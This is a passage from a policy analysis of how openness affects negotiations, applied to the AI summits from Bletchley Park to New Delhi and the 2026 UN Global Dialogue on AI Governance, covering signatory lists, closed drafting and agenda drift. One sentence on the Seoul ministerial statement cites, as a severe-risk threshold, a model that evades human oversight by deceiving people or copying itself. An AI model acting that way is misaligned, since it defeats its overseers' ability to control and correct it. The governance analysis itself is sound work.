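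The regional presidents paid more attention to their home districts once they expected publication, a result particularly relevant to diplomacy. Before the change, regional unemployment had no clear effect on how often they disagreed with the chairman. After it, Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that a typical president disagreed 29% of the time when regional unemployment was three percentage points below the national rate, and almost never when it was just over three points above. Presidents usually favoured higher interest rates than the chairman did, so local job losses brought their positions closer to his. In the researchers' model, these local pressures led to more policy errors under transparency, though not enough to cancel the overall gain.

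The Bank of England keeps some of the benefits of both openness and privacy. Its rate-setting committee meets for two days, talking freely on the first and mostly reading prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Members therefore have to defend their conclusions in public eventually, but can still try out bad ideas in private.

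### The Council of the European Union

In the Council of the European Union, ministers and officials from the member states negotiate EU laws. The Council is much closer to AI diplomacy than a central bank is, because its delegates answer to different publics and each wants a different deal. It began to release far more of its records after a 2001 regulation on public access to documents.

In *Striking a pose*, Cross found that governments in the Council of the European Union took more extreme opening positions when they knew that outsiders could observe them, which left them further apart at the start of negotiations. This fits the theory that representatives take a hard line to prove their loyalty to people at home. But an extreme opening position may still be only for show if everyone involved expects the government to abandon it later.

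Hagemann and Franchino (2016), in *Transparency vs efficiency*, combined data on EU Council negotiations from 1999 to 2014 with interviews of 23 politicians and senior officials. They found that publishing legislative records did not lead to deadlock or longer negotiations. They argue that it made agreement easier, because governments could tell more reliably which of their partners' objections were serious.

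In their argument, a government proposes an amendment and threatens to block the law if the others refuse it. Some of these threats are real and some are bluffs. Suppose the other governments value the original law at 10, the amended law at 6 and no law at 0. Accepting the amendment gives them 6 for certain. Refusing gives them 10 if the threat is a bluff and 0 if it is real. Refusing is therefore the better choice if more than 60% of threats are bluffs, but it will sometimes kill a law that accepting the amendment would have saved.

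Official records make bluffing riskier. If a government puts its opposition on the record and then votes for the unamended law, its next threat looks less credible. If the risk is high enough, only governments with serious objections will make threats, and the others can safely give way to them. Governments also stop seeking minor amendments, because these are no longer worth a public fight.

Publicity therefore helps here through the same mechanism that destroyed the deal in the earlier worked example. Unlike the governments in that example, those in the Council often don't know what the other side can accept, so the information may be worth more to them than the flexibility they lose.

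The two EU findings can both be true, since governments may start further apart and still finish on time. But both depend on which records the Council released. Cross (2013), in *Transparency in the Council of the European Union has increased*, found that the Council censored records much more often when governments disagreed strongly. Some of the hardest negotiations therefore stayed at least partly closed throughout the period Hagemann and Franchino studied. Their results are good evidence that a legislature of governments can publish a lot without becoming deadlocked, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it published everything.

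Hagemann and Franchino think the damage to reputation occurs mainly among the negotiators, who meet repeatedly, and less between a government and its voters. A written record that only the governments could read might therefore have some of the same effect as a public one.

### Summits with promises that people can count

The Nuclear Security Summits are a useful precedent for AI summits because leaders met regularly, did not negotiate a treaty, and made many specific promises in public. President Barack Obama convened the first in Washington in 2010 to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. About 50 governments took part. Because nuclear companies and outside experts held their own events alongside the summits, and officials prepared the leaders' communiqués in private, the series provides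 more evidence about public promises than about open attendance.

Each summit produced a communiqué that all the participants accepted. Governments could also pledge action at home, in what diplomats nicknamed "house gifts". From 2012, willing states could also sign joint pledges, called "gift baskets", which let them go further without waiting for everyone. In 2014, 35 states promised to build the International Atomic Energy Agency's security guidance into their national rules. Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, were not among the original signatories.

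The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that tracked the pledges and supported the aims of the nuclear security summits, judged in 2012 that states had carried out about 80% of their national pledges from 2010. In 2016 the White House said that states had carried out nearly three quarters of the more than 260 national pledges made at the first three summits. Ukraine, for example, had promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last of it left the country in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul.

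The timing suggests that the summit gave Ukraine a deadline, but the overall percentages are weaker evidence of the summit's effect than they seem. Governments wrote their own pledges, often knowing roughly what they could finish in two years. American programmes to remove such uranium from other countries were also under way well before 2010. A pledge to complete existing work counts as a success even if the work would have gone ahead anyway.

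The years after the last summit, in 2016, provide a second, rougher test of whether the meetings pushed governments to act. Russia had already stayed away from that summit. Follow-up then passed to the International Atomic Energy Agency and a contact group of officials, without regular meetings of leaders. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that scores countries' nuclear security, reported that progress had slowed markedly since the summits ended. The loss of the meetings could explain the slowdown, but so could governments having finished the easy tasks first, or worsening relations between Russia and the West.

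The G7 and G20 have a longer record. A research group at the University of Toronto selects some of each summit's commitments, often about 20 out of a hundred or more, and checks what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts the average to a percentage. The long-run average is around three quarters for the G7 and slightly lower for the G20.

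The conversion greatly changes how these scores sound. A summit at which every member complied only partially would average 0, which becomes 50%. If half the members complied fully and the other half partially, the average would be 0.5 and the published score 75%. A reader could easily take this to mean that governments kept three out of four promises, although only half of them had complied fully.

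The scores may also overstate governments' performance. A government can satisfy a promise to "support" or "promote" something with a speech or a small grant. Analysts look for relevant actions after the summit but usually cannot tell whether the summit caused them. If leaders avoid public promises that they expect to break, as defenders of audience-cost theory argue, a high score may mainly reflect cautious promises. The scores are better suited to comparing similar commitments, or members' records on the same commitment, than to judging whether summits work.

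### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum is the clearest example of an open forum that does not try to reach agreements. Governments created it after a 2005 UN summit in Tunis, where they could not settle who should control the internet's core systems. It has met every year since 2006. Companies, engineers, academics, campaigners and officials can take part on roughly equal terms. Its mandate gives it no power to make binding decisions or oversee existing institutions.

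Researchers who have studied the forum mostly describe indirect influence. People bring a problem to the forum, learn how others have handled it, and take the idea to a body that can act. Supporters point to internet exchange points, facilities where networks swap traffic locally instead of sending it abroad. Workshops at the forum helped engineers and regulators from African countries and elsewhere learn how to set them up. The forum also inspired well over a hundred national and regional versions. This effect is measurable, but it is better evidence that the format spread than that policies changed.

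The evidence is mostly case histories and participants' own accounts, with no obvious comparison group. An engineer who met a regulator at the forum might have met them elsewhere. In 2012 a UN working group on improving the forum recommended that it produce more tangible outputs, which suggests that even sympathetic governments had trouble seeing what it achieved.

The forum also had only a marginal role in the decision that mattered most to many of its participants. In 2016 the US government gave up its formal oversight of the internet's naming and numbering system. People from companies, governments and civil society worked out the detailed plan through ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, and its technical partners. Much of that process was also public, but unlike the forum, it had a specific proposal to produce and an institution that could carry it out. An open meeting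 can therefore lack influence more because of its mandate than because of its openness.

### Which findings could carry over to AI

Openness would probably make discussion less spontaneous in AI forums too. This happened at the Fed even though it released transcripts only after five years, whereas a webcast of an AI meeting reaches outsiders immediately. The effect could be smaller among diplomats, who often arrive with written instructions and so speak less spontaneously anyway. AI scientists and junior officials, who have reputations to build, might react more like the Fed's newcomers, preparing their statements better and asking fewer awkward questions.

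The estimated improvement in the Fed's decisions is less likely to carry over to negotiations between governments. Members of the Fed's committee serve one country and share a legal mandate, so hiding a personal bias can bring them closer to the right answer. A diplomat's job is to represent one side. The regional presidents' attention to local unemployment is therefore probably a better guide to how governments would behave than the committee's average accuracy.

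The EU finding that records help negotiators identify bluffs should apply best to standing bodies, such as some at the United Nations, in which the same governments meet often and take recorded positions. Two rivals that meet once or twice a year and never vote have fewer chances to build or lose a reputation for meaning what they say.

Governments own or closely license most weapons-usable nuclear material, the subject of the nuclear summits, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. A government that promises safety tests must pass a law, use its buying power or persuade the companies to cooperate, so it may fail to keep its word even when it wants to. Once a country has shipped its uranium away, the task is finished and inspectors can confirm that the uranium is gone, but a safety test covers only one model, which a company may replace within months.

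Inviting companies to make promises themselves removes one step, and the internet forum shows that governments and private operators can talk regularly without a treaty. But the nuclear pledges worked best where a named government had to finish a visible task by the next meeting. The equivalent for AI companies would be a promise about a particular practice, with a deadline and a way for someone outside the company to check it. The Toronto scores suggest that it would also help to write down in advance what counts as full compliance, and what each company was doing before it made its promise.

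The right delay before publication would also be different for AI negotiations. Arguments about interest rates are still informative after five years because similar choices recur, but the AI systems that delegates argued about would be long out of date by then, and the rules might be too. A delay of a year or two would let outsiders judge officials while the decisions still mattered, but it would give those officials less protection than the Fed's members had, and even the Fed's members became more guarded.

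## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits began in 2023 along similar lines to the nuclear security summits, where leaders met every two years and set one another deadlines without negotiating a treaty. There have been four AI summits so far, and each host published a declaration with a list of the governments that endorsed it. Press reports and even some specialists have got these lists wrong, so the declarations are worth checking.

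| | Bletchley Park, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | United Kingdom | South Korea and United Kingdom | France and India | India |
| Governments taking part | About 28, by invitation | 20 on the published list | Over 100 countries | About 118 countries |
| Companies | 40 industry bodies | 18 industry bodies | Chief executives and many other firms | Chief executives, plus a public expo |
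| Agenda | Risks of frontier AI | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Seven themes, mostly access, skills, science and growth |
| Main text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | New Delhi Declaration |
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
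| Took part but did not endorse | New Zealand, until October 2024 | China | United States, United Kingdom | About 30 countries |

### Who signed and who refused

At Bletchley Park, China and other governments signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again in 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls the document the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

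China did not join the leaders' session on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies as participants. Their agreement was more specific than the declaration. Governments would build the capacity to test new models for dangerous capabilities, before and after release, and share results where it was safe to do so. The smaller group may have got further because it met in private, had fewer members, or included only members on good terms with Washington, but the summit offers no way to separate these explanations.

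China also attended the Seoul summit six months later but did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK government reported in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that Chinese representatives from government, academia and companies had attended in person. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same day that China was at the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. Neither source explains why China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, were also missing from the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* gives Seoul "the same 28 participants" as Bletchley, which doesn't match the British records. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only 20 governments and omits eight countries that signed the ministers' statement.

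In Paris the refusals came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the statement, including China. (HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64, which includes the Vatican and the two regional unions.) A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, which the British government denied. The American reasons have to be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities more than its safety.

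Both governments refused to sign the statement even though it had no legal force, presumably because they saw some other drawback to signing. This is modest evidence that governments expect others to quote such texts back at them later, as the theory of rhetorical entrapment predicts.

Both returned to the list of endorsers in New Delhi, though the list took a few days to settle. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February, and that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total to 91. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala. Adding those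 two gives 89 countries and two organisations, so reports of "91 countries" are slightly off. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part, so roughly 30 attended without endorsing.

The list includes a remarkable combination of countries, with the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all on it. Rich countries also dominate it much less than they did the Bletchley list. Three African states signed at Bletchley and twelve in New Delhi. The number from Latin America and the Caribbean rose from two to twelve, counting the late additions. Nigeria and Türkiye signed at Bletchley but not in New Delhi.

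### From safety to investment and access

The hosts called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit, the third the AI Action Summit and the fourth the AI Impact Summit, and the summits' texts changed along with the names.

The Seoul summit produced the most detailed texts on safety. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts from that meeting. In the ministers' statement, governments said they would work with companies and researchers to define the point at which a model's risks become severe. Their examples included a model that gives terrorists meaningful help with biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, which gave the promise a specific subject and date that people could check.

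The text that governments adopted in Paris covered access to AI, avoiding market concentration, the future of work and energy use, but included no such thresholds. The governments also set up an observatory on AI's energy demand under the International Energy Agency. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

The New Delhi declaration went further in the same direction. It does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "human rights". The nearest equivalent is a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry, and policies that enable innovation. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Governments "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook six times, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that it exists without promising to act on it. The Indian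 organisers reported over $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

New signatories cannot fully explain why the 2026 New Delhi declaration never mentions risk, because 26 of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley text on catastrophic harm in 2023 also endorsed it. Some of those countries had changed government in between, most importantly the United States. The larger membership may still have contributed. Countries with no AI industry have more reason to worry about getting access to the technology than about how its developers test it, and a text that suits 89 governments will usually be blander than one that suits 28. The earlier signatories may have given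 up wording they still wanted in order to get more countries to sign.

None of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration has withdrawn its signature. Some of the early work continued elsewhere, including the safety commitments companies made in Seoul and the government institutes that test models. A summit declaration is a poor record of what each government was doing at home, because it shows only what they were willing to say together that week.

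### Texts that governments finish before the guests arrive

Visitors to these summits have had almost no chance to affect the main text, because officials finish it beforehand.

For Paris, the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU governments began approving the statement on 5 February and finished at 19:09 the next day, four days before the summit opened. The evidence for New Delhi is stronger. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a restricted draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. It is almost word for word the text that India published on 21 February. The published version corrects a few slips ("complimentarity" became "complementarity") and omits the blank space for the number of countries, but the substance is the same.

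Journalists had expected the declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday. The wording had barely changed, so the delay was probably about who would endorse it, although officials could also have renegotiated a sentence and then restored the original.

Governments negotiate the text of an AI summit in private, so the drafting is less open than in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where the chair publishes successive drafts and campaigners can propose other wording. Outsiders could still influence a summit's text by lobbying their own governments or through the working groups that France and India set up months in advance.

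### Who gets into the room

The British organisers wanted a small meeting because the venue was small and they wanted a tight focus, according to Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped plan Bletchley, in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that officials would invite people who had "already done thinking in this area". They held wider consultations beforehand. About 150 representatives came in the end, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

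For Bletchley and Seoul, the hosts published lists of the organisations attending, which anyone can count.

| Organisations on the published list | Bletchley Park | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 (host not listed) | 20 |
| International organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| Industry | 40 | 18 |
| Total | 120 | 50 |

Academic and civil-society bodies made up 38% of the organisations listed in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), compared with 18% in Seoul. Bletchley had the higher share despite its reputation for the strictest invitations, so a meeting's size and its exclusiveness are separate matters. Its selection was geographically narrow, however. About three quarters of its 46 academic and civil-society bodies were British or American, while one was African and one Latin American. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023)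 found that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. Selecting people who have "already done thinking" about frontier AI favours the places where companies build it.

Later hosts let in far more people. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, the first summit in the series that did not require an invitation. The Indian figure covers a week-long public event with an expo, so it is weak evidence of who talked to whom. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers did not admit civil society on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and chief executives. Similarly, the Paris working groups were open to outsiders, but access to the main summit was restricted. The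 paper calls this a "participation paradox", in which campaigners get more and more invitations to speak on panels but hardly any say over the agenda or the outcome.

Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, objected that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* called the earlier Paris summit a missed opportunity to offer an alternative to the technology companies' "bigger-is-better" view of AI.

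The critics have an interest in the remedy they propose, since Hickok and her co-authors work for organisations that want a larger role in these meetings and ran a side event in New Delhi for over 400 people. Their description of who could enter which room is specific, and the restricted draft from Brussels supports their claim that the panels had little connection to the text. It is less clear that better access would have produced a better declaration. Chatham House, which prefers smaller gatherings, predicted before the leaders met that overcrowding would keep the main track from making progress. Campaigners have not had a real say over the text at any summit, so neither side can cite one as evidence.

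The AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, holds in Geneva, is open in principle and free for many, but companies fill much of the programme. Almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies, according to Alanoca and Okolo, who also accuse the organisers of censoring Abeba Birhane, a researcher critical of the industry. For the 2026 summit, ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) promised free participation to delegations from governments, UN agencies and civil society, and 25% off for academic members. But member states could have unlimited "Gold" passes, while a non-governmental organisation accredited to the UN in Geneva could have two.

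Speakers' employers are an imperfect guide to their views, since a company scientist may criticise the industry and a university professor may consult for it. Still, a forum where half the speakers work for the companies under discussion will probably spend more time on what AI can do than on who should restrain it.

### Executives at the leaders' table

The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 was a meeting of governments, but AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. France had invited the leading American developers, Salesforce, the French company Mistral AI and several start-ups. Five partner countries (India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt) also took part in the summit's discussions. The leaders adopted nine declarations. In one, on protecting children online, they called for chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age,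 joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material, and common rules in place of separate national ones.

Tanner and colleagues call the invitation to the executives unprecedented. It may have been for the G7, but the leaders' session at Bletchley had been much the same. All seven G7 members attended that session, along with Australia, Singapore, South Korea, the EU and five of the companies that France later invited: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral.

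The public can learn less from the Évian lunch than from the Bletchley meeting. After Bletchley, the chair published a statement that recorded what governments and companies had each agreed to do about testing. At Évian the declarations came from the leaders alone, so nobody outside can tell whether the lunch affected them. Common rules across the G7 would suit companies that now face a different law in each country, but governments had their own reasons to want them. The leaders also seem to have passed over an earlier G7 project, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers report on their safety practices. Officials had updated it only the month before, but the leaders' texts did not mention it. Because the lunch was closed, the public cannot know whether any executive argued against the scheme or the leaders just had other priorities.

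Other bodies are copying the arrangement. In July 2026 the ITU, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and the chief executive of Salesforce launched an AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in all, include presidents, prime ministers, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and other firms.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most durable product is a scientific report. At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a review of what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the academics writing it. A panel with members from the participating countries advised them.

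The *International AI Safety Report* was timed to the summits. An interim version appeared shortly before Seoul, where ministers said they looked forward to the full report before Paris. The full report came out in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026, two weeks before New Delhi. It kept to this schedule even after the summits' own declarations had moved on to other subjects. It also continued without its most important backer, the United States, which Chatham House notes did not support the latest edition.

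At a private discussion in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants thought that different international forums were converging on a similar set of AI risks, partly because of this report and one from the UN's new scientific panel. That is encouraging, but the two reports are not independent, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. The forums could also agree on the risks and still be far from agreeing on what to do about them.

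The summit gave the report the endorsement of China and two dozen other governments at the outset. Britain could have commissioned such a report without a summit, but collecting those endorsements one by one would have been harder. The report also did not require governments to agree any further on policy, which may be why it survived when the work on risk thresholds did not.

### Do hosts bring momentum and drift?

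Shortly before the Paris summit, the economist Lucia Velasco and 29 co-authors published *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an analysis of how governments should organise the summits. For each of five design choices, the paper compares three or four options with the practice of bodies such as the G7, G20 and UN climate conferences, and recommends one option or a mixture.

| Design choice | Practice up to New Delhi | Recommendation | Plans for Geneva, 2027 |
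|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Governments volunteer | Countries bid, regions take turns, and members choose two years ahead | Switzerland, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2028 |
| Secretariat | None; the host's own officials | A small core team that stays on from summit to summit | Swiss officials under a special delegate |
| Participants | The host decides | A core group with set criteria, plus the host's guests | Governments, business, academia and civil society |
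| Agenda | The host decides | Past, present and next hosts plan together | Two priorities set by the Swiss government |
| Frequency | 6 to 12 months apart | Yearly, with a technical meeting in between | 16 months after New Delhi |

Their main proposal is to split the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the most advanced AI and have a fixed membership of perhaps 15 countries and the EU, chosen by criteria such as technical capability and jurisdiction over leading developers. It would include China, India and the leading AI companies, the companies as observers if necessary. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest, and the host could set its agenda and invite whomever it liked. Velasco and her co-authors hope this would keep a small group working on the hardest problems from one summit to the next without shutting everyone else out.

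The obvious objection is that it would let the big powers and the companies make the decisions and leave everyone else with only discussion. Civil-society groups made much the same complaint in New Delhi. The authorship matters here because Henry de Zoete, a lead author, had run the British side of the first two summits, and another author works on policy at Google DeepMind, which would get a seat in Track 1.

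According to the analysis, a host who controls the agenda has a strong reason to make the summit succeed, which creates momentum. But topics then change from year to year, and governments may drop unfinished work, so the series loses direction. This claim can be checked against later events.

The summit series has no budget or secretariat, yet a government has always offered to host the next meeting, usually for openly national reasons. British parliamentarians suggested an AI summit in London as early as 2018, to give the country a role beside larger powers. The Swiss Federal Council wants to strengthen Switzerland's position as a research and innovation hub by hosting. But the gaps between summits have grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen, so the series has been losing momentum if frequency is a measure of it.

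Some commitments and ideas from earlier summits have been dropped at later ones. Ministers in Seoul promised proposals on severe risks in time for Paris, but the Paris summit adopted none. The British chair's summary from Bletchley lists more ambitious ideas that participants agreed to revisit in Seoul and Paris. Two of these were that developers might have to prove some models safe before releasing them, and that governments might test models during training. Neither idea appears in the Paris or New Delhi texts. Hickok and colleagues want quite different things from the summits than de Zoete does, but they also complain that nobody tracks what happens to commitments between one host and the next.

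It is harder to show that the hosts caused this. France had chosen its broader themes during 2024, before the American election, which suggests that the host's preferences mattered. But the agenda had started to widen in Seoul, when Britain was still a co-host and innovation and inclusivity joined safety as priorities. And by the Paris summit, the new American administration was hostile to the original subject, frontier safety. A permanent Track 1 would have included the United States, so it might have kept frontier safety on the agenda in name while agreeing on nothing. Velasco et al. partly concede this when they write that governments' commitment will matter more than any particular design.

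The test is also weak. The paper was written after two summits, when the French plans were already known, so it could predict only the results in Paris and the whole of New Delhi. The claim that hosts bring both momentum and drift also fits almost any outcome. It is more useful to claim only that promises with no institution responsible for them will lapse when a new host takes over. The risk thresholds had no such institution and lapsed, while the scientific report had a chair, staff and a publication date, and continued.

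Geneva will host a summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which brings back a word that had disappeared in New Delhi. The priorities look a little like two tracks, but the Swiss have announced no restricted core group. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will coordinate the preparations. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and said that sponsors would have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

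The Swiss have mixed open and closed methods from the start. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026) describes an invitation-only round table in April 2026 alongside an open call for written comments. More consultations, open to companies, researchers and civil society, are due before the summit. They would be more useful if the organisers also published a draft declaration early enough for people to object to it. Earlier hosts appear not to have done this.

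## The UN Global Dialogue of 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It had no text prepared in advance, unlike the AI summits, where officials finished the texts before the guests arrived. Governments and people from outside government spoke, and two ambassadors later published a summary that nobody had to approve.

### How states set it up

The Dialogue originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN member states adopted in September 2024. In it, they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments and others could discuss how to govern the technology. They took most of another year to work out the details. According to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the organisers consulted governments on 17 January and 19 February 2025, and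 companies, academics and campaigners separately on 18 February.

Governments then negotiated a resolution in New York, and outsiders could read at least some of the drafts. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the version of 24 June, which added a sentence limiting the resolution to non-military AI. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The most open of the AI forums thus began with an ordinary negotiation between states, which agreed to hold talks. There was less agreement than the adoption without a vote suggests. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States spoke against the project at the Security Council a month later, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue.

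The president of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-chairs for each session of the Dialogue. The co-chairs for 2026, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent about six months consulting governments and other stakeholders. They grouped the resolution's seven topics into four thematic sessions. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* matches these sessions to the paragraphs of the resolution.

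| Session | Topics, with their letters in the resolution |
|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities and implications | (c) social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
| 2. Bridging AI divides | (b) capacity-building; (g) open-source software, open data and open models |
| 3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) safety; (d) compatibility between different countries' rules |
| 4. Human rights and oversight | (e) human rights; (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight |

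People from outside government helped to run these sessions. Gabon's digital minister chaired the first with a co-founder of the software company Yellow.ai, and Senegal's chaired the second with the director of the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats. This was an improvement on the AI summits, where campaigners had complained of getting places on panels but no say in the agenda. However, the Dialogue's co-chairs had already chosen the themes.

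The Global Dialogue had less dialogue than its name implies. *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the second afternoon, records the director of the Diplo Foundation saying that 43 people had spoken in three hours at the session on AI divides. That is about four minutes each, with no time for replies. At that afternoon's plenary for national statements, the chairs stopped after 27 speakers, apologised to the delegations still waiting and asked them to email their speeches.

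### What a summary gains and loses

The main advantage of having no negotiated text is that no government can block one. Under the consensus rule in the autonomous weapons talks, Russia could hold up a whole meeting. At the Dialogue in Geneva, a government that disliked the proceedings could only say so or stay away. Sceptical governments could also attend with little political risk. The United States and Britain had to refuse the Paris statement in public, but governments at the Dialogue were not asked to endorse one. A summary can also report disagreements that negotiators usually obscure with vague wording in a declaration.

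In exchange, the Dialogue produces only a co-chairs' summary, which commits no government to anything. Global Partners Digital, a British organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, notes that the summary is not negotiated, "which reduces its political weight". Rhetorical entrapment, or pressing a government to act on what it has said publicly, depends on the government's own words, and any government can dismiss this summary as the impression of two ambassadors. The UN partly makes up for this by publishing national statements on its website, where anyone can quote them.

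Governments in a negotiation also have to show which words they cannot accept, as the EU's ministers do when they put an objection on the record. A minister in Geneva could praise human rights, open models and a global fund in the same speech without choosing between them or funding any of them.

It can also be unclear whether a position belongs to the whole meeting or to individual speakers. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, opens by saying that the Dialogue "has called for" such a system. Many speakers, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, had called for one, but the meeting as a whole had adopted nothing.

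### The written submissions

Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first in the more than 1,500 written submissions. Most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored well.

The questionnaire, as reproduced in the reply from the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich economies, asked respondents to select at most four of the seven themes as priorities for urgent action. If the rankings come from that question, they measure how many respondents selected each theme, not how strongly they felt about it. If ten governments all selected capacity-building as their least important choice, and nine of them also selected safety as their most important, capacity-building would still rank first. The gap between governments and everyone else could therefore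 be much smaller than the rankings suggest.

The submissions give some reason to doubt that the split is between poor countries, which want access to AI, and rich ones, which are freer to worry about its risks. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. If most groups outside government still ranked safety first, many African and Asian organisations probably did too. Governments may put capacity first partly because they would receive the help. Some ministers also treated capacity as a condition for safety. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance", and Malawi's said that countries without the money to meet high standards must either accept unacceptable risks or be left behind.

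Many organisations used the consultation to ask for a stronger role. CCIA (2026), a US technology trade association, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted an agenda grounded in international human rights law.

It is hard to tell what difference any of this made. The resolution listed safety first among its seven topics. The co-chairs put it in the third session, after opportunities and divides, an order closer to the governments' ranking than to any other group's. Aneja and Gupta read this order as a sign that the UN assumes more access to AI is always good. However, the order of an agenda is weak evidence of priorities, and the co-chairs also had to keep every government's support. Participants at a side event in Geneva, which the Global Network Initiative helped to organise, complained more generally that international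 AI forums do not show how outsiders' contributions shape the results.

The same alliance of companies and human rights groups later published a *Civil Society Read Out Report* listing points its contributors thought the co-chairs' summary should recognise. There was no draft text to amend, so the obvious alternative was to lobby the two co-chairs, who would write the summary.

### Who came

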